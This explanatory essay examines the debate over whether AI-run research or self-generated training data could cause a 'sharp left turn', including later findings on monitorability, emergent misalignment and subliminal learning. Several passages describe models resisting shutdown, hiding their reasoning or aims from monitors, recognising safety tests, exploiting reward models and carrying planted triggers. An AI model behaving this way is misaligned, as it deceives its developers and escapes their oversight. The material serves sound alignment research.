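# Quintin Pope on whether AI-driven research or self-generated data could cause a sharp left turn

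## What Pope claimed and what he was answering

The sharp left turn is an AI safety scenario in which a system's capabilities (what it is able to do) suddenly become far broader, and the methods that had kept its behaviour in line with its developers' wishes stop working at the same time. Alignment is how far a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, described the scenario in *A central AI alignment problem*.

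The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in April 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Soares had used human evolution as his central example, and Pope argued that the example gives no reason to expect anything similar from AI. He accepted that AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they produce and gather their own training data, but he expected alignment to survive both. The essay later won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted two long rebuttals in October 2023, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Jan Kulveit.

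### Soares's claim

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that performs well far outside its training conditions, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution first selecting them over generations for rocket engineering. He also expects that the system's alignment will not generalize to these new conditions as its capabilities do.

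He illustrates this with a fictional laboratory, OpenMind. Its staff use games and simulations to train an AI to pursue goals they describe in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. This goes smoothly until the AI's capabilities start to improve beyond its training. It still judges situations accurately, but it is no longer willing to accept shutdown, because a capable system can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving whatever goal it has.

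Soares explains the difference with the image of an attractor well, a low point that things roll towards from many directions. Many different training tasks teach the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, so training keeps pushing a system towards them. No similar force pushes its goals towards those of its developers, since a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal.

Soares uses human evolution to argue about both alignment and speed. On alignment, natural selection favoured apes that spread their genes (biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness), which produced animals with hunger and sexual desire. Those drives served that end well enough at the time, but when humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. On speed, Soares points out that the one known case of general intelligence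 produced a sharp jump in capability, with humans using machines to far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo. He lists some replies he has heard, including that humans pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, and declines to argue the point further. Pope's essay develops the reply about culture in detail.

Soares's argument does not depend on AI improving AI. In a note, he calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, "one way to take a sharp left turn", but says he is referring to intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. So even proving that AI-run research and self-generated data are harmless would not rule out other routes to Soares's scenario.

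### Pope's account of the human case

Pope describes human history as two learning processes, one inside the other. Natural selection, the outer optimizer, shaped the brain's learning rule, the inner optimizer. In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the species' genes carries over. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture, so each generation starts with better material to learn from.

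The size of the effect is a rough estimate. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes roughly 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation (about 630 million seconds), in which time selection makes one. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The one part in 10,000 is a guess, but even at one part in ten million, culture would still be ahead by a factor of more than 100. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but he offers no measurement.

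On this account, an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste until culture preserved some of it, and brains did not suddenly become much better. Pope argues that to set up the same situation in AI, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

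Developers put most of their compute (the computing power used in training) into a single large model. They train it by gradient descent, the standard method, which makes many small changes to a network's weights, each reducing error. OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubted that all its tuning runs together used as much compute as the final run. Researchers have also tried nested training, which puts one training loop inside another. One method used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner loop than on the outer, and later work reached about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed.

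Developers do start each new model from scratch, which looks wasteful in the same way evolution was. Pope answers that compute grows geometrically from one leading model to the next. If each model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering all of that earlier compute would not speed up progress much.

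Kulveit sees waste in what models lose when a conversation ends. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a fresh chat to check whether it still knows. The loss is rather like that of an animal's knowledge when it dies. One commenter on the debate answered on Pope's behalf that models use little compute to learn within a conversation compared with what developers use for training, so saving all of that learning would not produce a way of learning more powerful than gradient descent. The commenter added "at least currently", and the argument does depend on that ratio of compute, which can change.

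A later commenter asked whether long chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, had brought AI closer to the evolutionary pattern. The reply was that training can use the content of the reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot pass what an animal saw to its offspring through genes, and that the model does not start from scratch after each problem. These differences are real, but they don't show how much learning is still wasted.

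Pope has a separate answer to the condom example. He argues that each person learns afresh from the surroundings they grow up in, so ancient and modern humans are different training runs on different data, not one system that trained in one environment and then misbehaved in another. The brain's reward system also did not track genetic fitness itself, which makes the divergence easy to predict. Mowshowitz was not reassured, since developers also keep training new systems on new data. But his objection does not affect Pope's point, which was only that the human case is a poor example of a trained AI changing its behaviour once in use.

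### Fast takeoff without a sharp left turn

A sharp left turn is a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, in which alignment also breaks. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible, and he names two mechanisms that could produce one. The first is AI systems contributing to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. The second is AI systems seeking out training data that gives them useful new abilities. For example, an AI working on bioengineering might gather and analyse biological data in a cycle much faster than human science. Pope considers the second mechanism riskier.

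He draws four consequences from replacing the evolutionary story with these mechanisms:

- Takeoff would be less abrupt than the human one, because neither mechanism suddenly releases a learning process many times faster than everything before it.
- It would be easier to navigate, because researchers can already run experiments on both mechanisms with existing systems.
- The gains would be less general, because human breadth came from a long widening of the available knowledge, and nothing in that history suggests a jump in generality without new data to match.
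- Alignment techniques, meaning methods for making or checking that a model behaves as intended, would mostly carry over, an expectation Pope supports by setting eight such techniques against eleven recent advances in capabilities.

Mowshowitz disputed most of this list. He argued that experiments on today's systems help with navigation only if their results still apply once systems are dangerously general, which is itself in dispute. On generality, he noted that humans kept running into bottlenecks and then used abilities from one field to get past obstacles in another, and he saw no reason why AI systems would not do the same.

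### Does anyone know why humans took off?

Pope's case against using evolution as evidence has a simple form in probability theory, which he set out in his reply to Mowshowitz. Let G stand for the idea that general features of learning processes cause sharp left turns, and let H stand for the human one. How far H should raise anyone's confidence in G depends on the ratio

P(H given G) / P(H given not-G).

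Pope reads Soares as saying that the probability of H is close to 1 with G and close to 0 without it, which would make the human case strong evidence for G. Pope holds that the waste in evolution was enough to make H nearly certain with or without G. Both probabilities are then close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the human case gives almost no evidence about G.

Mowshowitz challenged this with a counterfactual. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness all along, he argued, everyone would surely feel better about AI, so the actual history should make them feel somewhat worse. The logic is sound if such a world was ever a real possibility. Pope replied that it was close to impossible, and that seeing it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimisation processes gain capabilities. The disagreement is therefore about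 how well anyone understands what happened to humans.

Kulveit thinks nobody understands well enough why humans took off. He points out that animals also pass on what they learn, through parental teaching, imitation, hormones and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. To Kulveit, these neurons seem suited to copying behaviour on a large scale. If passing on learning were enough, many species should have taken off. His other candidate explanations include a social arms race that rewarded ever larger brains, selection for cooperative temperaments, and the appearance of ideas that spread from brain to brain and evolve in their own right.

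Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass knowledge to their young are roughly saturated. Each generation receives about as much from its parents as the last one did, which gives it a fixed advantage over genes alone. Human culture lets the amount passed on keep growing, so the brain's fast learning raises the rate of progress as well as the starting point. Kulveit was not persuaded, because imitation seems to have spare capacity. He thought animals pass on no more because the benefits of doing so would not outweigh the drawbacks.

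Saturation would explain why animal traditions do not snowball. But Pope's only measure of whether the channel is full is the lack of growth that saturation is supposed to explain, and he said he was not trying to show why humans were the exception. This matters for the forecast because if what made humans different was something small and specific, such as symbolic language, then a minor change set off an enormous one, and AI might be one such change away from its own jump. Kulveit is wary of anyone who draws firm lessons from evolution in either direction, and he does not conclude that it supports Soares.

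All of this weakens Pope's "less abrupt" claim, because he is comparing an AI takeoff with the human one. If he is right about what caused the human takeoff, the comparison is with a speed-up of around 100,000 times, and a far smaller speed-up in AI could still leave developers no time to test a safety method between one model and the next. If Kulveit is right, nobody has identified what made the human takeoff abrupt, so nobody can say whether AI development lacks it. Mowshowitz looked at the timeline instead. He argued that AI systems that match human researchers, run at machine speed and work in many copies could lead to vast superintelligence within years, and "That seems like a sharp enough left turn to me." Pope answered that Mowshowitz had described a fast takeoff but had not yet said anything about alignment.

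In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But he objects that Pope explains only how people transmit ideas, not how they select and build on them.

### How much Pope was claiming

A commenter on the essay complained that Pope had answered a narrower argument than the one Soares made. Pope had described gradient descent creating some "inner thing" that then gains capabilities faster than gradient descent can supply them, but Soares never mentions gradient descent. The commenter said Soares's argument concerns a level of ability, human or above, at which a system can reflect, deceive and have ideas that no human has had, no matter how it got there or how much optimisation went into it. The commenter's example was Auto-GPT, an early program that used language models to carry out tasks. Volunteers kept improving it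 without training the models further.

Pope replied that Soares plainly had current training methods in mind. He said that an Auto-GPT that could improve its own code would be just the kind of inner thing he had described, and that much of the essay deals with gains that do not come from gradient descent.

That is a fair defence of the essay's coverage, but the commenter has a point about its target. Soares's attractor well argument doesn't depend on billionfold waste or nested learners, so it still stands without the comparison to evolution. LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page leaves speed out of its definition, which requires only that capabilities generalise across many domains and that earlier alignment properties do not. Pope asks why, without evolution, anyone would single out the idea that generality will surge just as alignment fails. Another commenter answered that a system that suddenly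 becomes more general has new beliefs and many more possible actions, so the question of whether it will behave well has to be asked again.

Pope narrowed the scope of his argument after a commenter suggested that a better algorithm could give a single training run abilities that no earlier run had. He first replied that no developer would suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more compute than its rivals, though the commenter had not said that one would. He then agreed that jumps from other sources, such as better algorithms, were more likely, and said that his essay was mainly about what evolution can and cannot show.

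Pope clarified the scope of his claims about the two takeoff mechanisms in an exchange with Mowshowitz, who had read the second half of the essay as a general case that alignment is easy. Pope emphatically rejected that reading. He meant that neither AI-run research nor self-generated data will in itself cause misalignment. Someone could accept this and still expect disaster if they believe that greater capabilities lead to misalignment through some other cause.

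Mowshowitz admitted that he had overgeneralised, but he still thought his reading was reasonable because the four consequences together sounded to him very much like "alignment is easy". He also asked why Pope would discuss so many techniques and advances if readers were not meant to learn something about the future from the results. Mowshowitz expects that large enough gains in capabilities will break alignment under every known technique, so an argument that holds everything else fixed leaves out the risk he fears.

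Both men can find support in the essay because it contains a causal claim and a forecast. The causal claim is the narrow one that Pope defended. The forecast is that alignment techniques will mostly keep working across a jump that either mechanism produces. This forecast could be wrong even if the causal claim is right. Suppose AI-run research led to a model clever enough to hide its aims from the people checking it. The techniques would have failed, even though the research would not have caused the misalignment in Pope's sense.

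## AI systems doing AI research

Pope expects alignment techniques to keep working when AI systems do AI research. He assumes that these systems will do much the same work as human researchers, only faster, and in his view human advances in capabilities have not broken the techniques.

The feedback loop is simple. A model helps researchers find a better way to train, they use it to train the next model, and that model can help more. A toy model shows why Pope expects a sharp upward bend once AI systems contribute more than humans do. Suppose human researchers add to capabilities at a steady rate h, and AI systems add at a rate kC, where C is their own level of capability. The total rate is

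h + kC.

While AI's contribution, kC, is small compared with the human contribution, h, progress is about as fast as it would be without AI help. When kC reaches h, progress is twice as fast as it would be with humans alone. From then on, most progress comes from AI, whose contribution grows as C grows. If good ideas become harder to find, k falls and progress speeds up more gradually.

Human history contains no such loop, so Pope argues from the recent record of AI development instead.

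### Eighty-eight pairs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capabilities advances. He does not expect "catastrophic interference" in any of the 88 pairs, where interference means how much effectiveness a technique loses when developers adopt an advance.

The techniques include training on human feedback, Constitutional AI (in which a model revises text to fit written principles and then trains on the result), behavioural tests that models help write, and feedback on the steps of a model's reasoning. The advances include better optimizers, new network designs, and more efficient ways to spread training across many chips.

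Pope expects human-feedback training to transfer well to models built using the Chinchilla scaling laws. In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. The Chinchilla laws describe the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Under these laws, the best model for a given budget is smaller and learns from more text than under OpenAI's earlier laws. Developers still get the same kind of network giving the same kind of answers, so people can compare those answers as before.

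Pope expects more trouble when developers combine human-feedback training with RETRO, an architecture that looks up passages in a text database while generating text. The training settings that suited an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) might no longer work, and anyone analysing the system would also have to account for the retrieval mechanism. He thinks ordinary engineering could solve both problems, and that researchers could adapt their existing tests of behaviour without starting again.

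Pope makes one major exception, for techniques that depend on the internal structure of a trained network. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. Convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition, need different interpretability methods from transformers and probably contain different internal circuits. A change of architecture could make much of this work obsolete, which is one reason Pope is sceptical of interpretability as an alignment technique. One of his own eight techniques may also fall under the exception, because it searches a model's internal activity for signs of what it represents as true, though researchers can refit it to each new model.

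Pope thinks measuring interference is very important, and he says an easy way to start is to pick a technique and an advance at random, apply the advance, and check whether the technique works less well. He reports no such measurements, so his judgments about the 88 pairs are predictions. His evidence is that developers adopted these advances without trying to keep them compatible with alignment work, and the techniques kept working. He expects even less interference if developers do try.

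The count of 88 pairs makes this record look stronger than it is. Three of the eleven advances mainly make training cheaper, so 24 of the pairs were unlikely to cause trouble. Testing pairs would also miss advances that are harmful only in combination with each other, and eleven advances allow 2,036 combinations of two or more. AI systems working quickly could introduce many changes at once.

### Stronger models and weaker checks

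One commenter thought Pope had listed the wrong kind of capabilities advance. People who worry about a sharp left turn, the commenter wrote, mean a new ability, such as translating accurately between English and French, not a change to the training process. The commenter said that the abilities that had emerged so far had not clashed with alignment techniques, but that a single larger model might gain later ones at nearly the same point in training. The commenter was unsure that this would happen but wanted developers to prepare for it.

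Pope had chosen his list to fit the mechanism. He later explained to Mowshowitz that if AI systems do capabilities research the way humans do, they will produce more changes of this sort, and that the important question is how much those changes interfere with alignment. But developers adopt such changes to make models more capable. Enough of them together would produce the new abilities the commenter had in mind, and nobody in 2023 could test a technique against abilities that no model yet had.

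Another commenter argued that the pairs looked safe because the techniques were weak and the advances small. Human-feedback training only has to nudge a model that is already fairly cooperative. Controlling a model that resists changes to its goals would be harder, and the commenter expected a technique strong enough to do it to be more easily disrupted by changes in the system. AI systems that invented entirely new training methods would also change far more at once than any item on Pope's list.

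A third objection is that most of the listed techniques correct bad behaviour as it appears, so they would fail on a model that hides its bad behaviour. The commenter who raised this asked for an example of a system whose developers instilled values early and then greatly increased its capabilities without further correction. Pope's list doesn't include one, because developers apply these techniques again to each new model. The objection also makes his exception for interpretability more serious. If developers could no longer trust a model's behaviour, they would need to look inside it, using the methods that Pope thinks are most likely to break when architectures change.

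Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, accepted that the techniques' record is some evidence, since they could have failed and that would have been bad news. He still predicted that greater capabilities will break known techniques. One commenter replied that nearly all the evidence contradicted this, because more capable models were easier to work with and techniques from weaker models usually worked better on them. Another asked whether this would still be true of a model that was scheming against its developers.

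The same person gave an example that doesn't involve scheming. The model that predicts human preferences makes mistakes, and a more capable system can find and exploit more of them, so the same amount of training can give worse results with a more capable system. Stopping the training earlier would probably fix this, so the example fits Pope's expectation of small problems with engineering solutions. It also shows that the claim "more capable models are easier to align" depends on developers noticing the problem and adjusting.

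By late 2026 researchers had clearer evidence of interference, though it concerned a technique that was not on Pope's list. Developers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found them better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked, and concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace monitoring of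 written reasoning.

This is close to the measurement Pope called for, and it counts against his forecast that techniques will mostly carry over. But the loss has been gradual, and it doesn't show that the models' goals have become worse. It also doesn't contradict his narrower claim that AI-run research will not in itself cause misalignment, because better pretraining would have this effect whether people or AI systems discovered the improvements.

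### How abrupt would it be?

Mowshowitz disputed Pope's expectation that AI takeoff would be less abrupt than humanity's. He accepted that AI systems might take over research one role at a time, but thought this would make little difference. He pictured some years in which AI speeds up the work, followed by months in which humans are mostly uninvolved. By comparison, agricultural civilisation lasted millennia, industrial civilisation centuries and the information age decades.

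One of Pope's defenders replied that Mowshowitz should have considered relative speed, because the human case was dangerous due to how far the inner learner (the brain) outpaced the outer optimizer (natural selection). On this view, if AI research also improves gradient descent, the outer process speeds up too and continues to control what the model learns. Pope had pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can choose how often to supervise a running system and can intervene whenever they want.

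This is a good answer to one version of the danger, in which a model learns faster on its own than gradient descent changes it. But gradient descent only optimizes for the objective that developers give it, and people choose objectives and check results at human speed. If models improved a hundred times faster but checking did not speed up, training could still control what a model learns while pushing it towards a badly chosen goal. Another commenter noted that a model might also behave during training in ways that kept its goals from changing, which would not require it to learn faster than gradient descent.

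Experiments may limit the speed of AI research more than thinking does. A commenter imagined a person who needs a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that needs an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment is a three-week training run, the person achieves 0.5 successes per 28 days and the AI 0.75 per 21 days, so the AI is only twice as productive despite being far better at designing experiments. This result depends heavily on the length of the run. If the run took one day, the AI would be about twelve times as productive.

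OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks needed more help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged the results.

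Even a doubling in seven months does not put OpenAI past the bend in Pope's curve. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. At 90% the speed-up would be tenfold, so most of the acceleration would come late. The real figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are probably the more suitable ones. However, agents can also save time on tasks they don't finish alone.

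Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has changed more dramatically. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on an unseen sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute.

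Pope's feedback loop could produce such a break, but so could other things. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that, according to its president, brought together two years of research. On this account, the curve bent because a backlog of mostly human work was released at once. gw did not claim to know that this was right, but thought any more exciting explanation had to be more convincing than this one.

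The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI found that the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. One of the four measures it examined, based on coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

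In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), another LessWrong user used the index to question the role of automation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. But each company had sped up only once and by a similar amount, so Anthropic might simply have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

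OpenAI's loss broke its trend when the Epoch index and METR's own index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

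Progress has clearly accelerated, but nobody has shown how much of the acceleration comes from AI systems doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to better use of compute. Such gains resemble the advances on Pope's list. A sevenfold change in one measure is far smaller than the speed-up Pope describes in human history, but it could still leave little time for safety testing.

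### Learning from current systems

Mowshowitz says Pope's claim that experiments on current systems will make takeoff easier to navigate "assumes the conclusion". The findings on visible reasoning partly support Pope, however, because tests on successive models showed that a safety method was getting weaker while developers could still respond. But such tests work only if models behave normally during them, and researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often by detecting that their surroundings looked fake. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model normally behaves if the model can recognise the test, and Pope's argument depends on good results remaining informative as capabilities grow.

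Experiments also take time, and developers would have to protect that time during a fast takeoff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and said companies must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. But he noted that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

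A limit on pretraining loss alone can miss large capability gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the pause looking for better ways to train.

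Developers might instead try to speed up safety work along with everything else. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's Superalignment project, under the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to do this by building human-level AI researchers and putting enough of them to work on alignment. There is now some evidence that this can work. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

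This supports Pope's forecast, because the feedback loop can improve alignment techniques as well as capabilities. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. The experiment doesn't show whether they could do the same for a failure that a much more capable model was trying to hide, since the score might then be wrong.

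## AI systems producing their own training data

Pope considers self-generated data riskier than AI-run research because he thinks models get their values mostly from their training data. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that swapping Adam, a standard optimizer, for a newer one called Lion would hardly affect how nice a language model is, but changing its training data could affect this a great deal. If AI systems select or write the training data for models that then select or write the next batch, Pope sees a risk of "strange feedback loops" that take AI away from human values.

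Constitutional AI was already a mild version of this in 2023. If a model slightly misinterprets one of its written principles, the error goes into the text it rewrites, and the model trained on that text may do the next round of rewriting.

Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, for three reasons:

- Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it likelier to do similar things in similar situations.
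- Language models already train on an enormous variety of internet text. If a small part of the data could easily wreck alignment, current techniques would already fail on current models.
- There is no store of wasted learning like the one evolution left for human culture to release.

The point about wasted learning limits how sudden a jump could be, but values could also drift slowly, so the case for safety depends mostly on the other two reasons. Pope is confident only about first-order effects, meaning the direct effects of a round of training. He admits that second-order effects may be less predictable, especially in the long term, when future models train on the outputs of current ones.

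A commenter thought two known weaknesses counted against the claim about small parts of the data. Attackers can use a little training data to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. Users can also find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The commenter conceded that neither example is perfect, since most alignment techniques don't target hidden triggers and jailbreaks may not result from a small amount of data.

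Mowshowitz gave much the same reply to this claim as he gave about the record of alignment techniques. He expects more capable models to learn everything in their data more efficiently, so flaws that do little harm now could become dangerous.

Pope's argument also relies on the training data being varied. Internet text has millions of authors, whose mistakes and biases differ. Text from a single model repeats that model's biases throughout, so a dataset full of it differs from a varied dataset with a few flawed parts.

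### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception to the idea that training mainly affects similar behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so it depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on the code itself.

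Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested the copies on 44 questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obvious errors, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

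Pope could reply that the behaviours are similar for the model in a way that people miss. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If a model treats insecure code as something a malicious character would write, then advising someone to rob a bank is similar behaviour. This reply preserves Pope's rule but makes it less useful, because developers would need to know in advance what a model will treat as similar.

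Side effects are usually smaller than intended ones. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues pushed three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, using instructions, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The average change in each of the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target. That average ignores direction, so it also counts random noise and general drift unrelated to the target.

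This is good evidence for Pope's first-order claim, but some of the side effects were worrying. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so individual results are less certain than the average. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, its forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. The effects of the same fine-tuning on other models correlated with them at 0.71. Pope's advice to run experiments looks sound here, even though the effects are hard to work out by reasoning alone.

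Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its scores across all 19 were 11.3 percentage points higher on average. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

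In another version, with examples from many fields, the model also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples that follow a written constitution reduced harmful answers in categories of safety problem that the researchers had left out of the training.

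These results make Constitutional AI look safer than emergent misalignment alone would suggest, because training on data that shows good character can improve a model's behaviour well beyond the subjects the data covers. But bad data can also worsen behaviour broadly, so the outcome depends on whether the model that writes the data has good judgement.

### How much bad data does it take?

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence against Pope's claim about small parts of the data. In the original experiment, insecure code made up the whole fine-tuning set, which came after all the model's other training. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly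 misaligned.

Training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A developer who noticed the problem could fix it with little extra training, which is what Pope means by a manageable risk.

However, a flawed model that wrote training data on many subjects would probably spread its errors across them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

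### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pass on its traits through the data it generates, even after developers filter out the bad examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely properly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

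Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own weights change by

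Δ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

δ · Δ = η|Jδ|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. This holds for any input, whether a list of numbers, a poem or something else. The two models must share a starting point because the argument requires them to have the same J. The same change could have an entirely different effect in a network with different weights.

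The theorem covers only a small change and a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep moving the student in the teacher's direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer is impossible, because a student with different weights could not recover the same bias from the patterns in the numbers.

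Later experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo compared small models that shared some, all or none of their starting weights and training history. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the target animal more readily than any control student, and the typical gain over a matched control was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% of students beat every control student, and the typical gain was less than one point. Students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage under a second method, in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

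Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues observed it in another model trained that way. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, students trained with a particular opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same instruction and in 13% when tested with none, compared with 9% for the original model.

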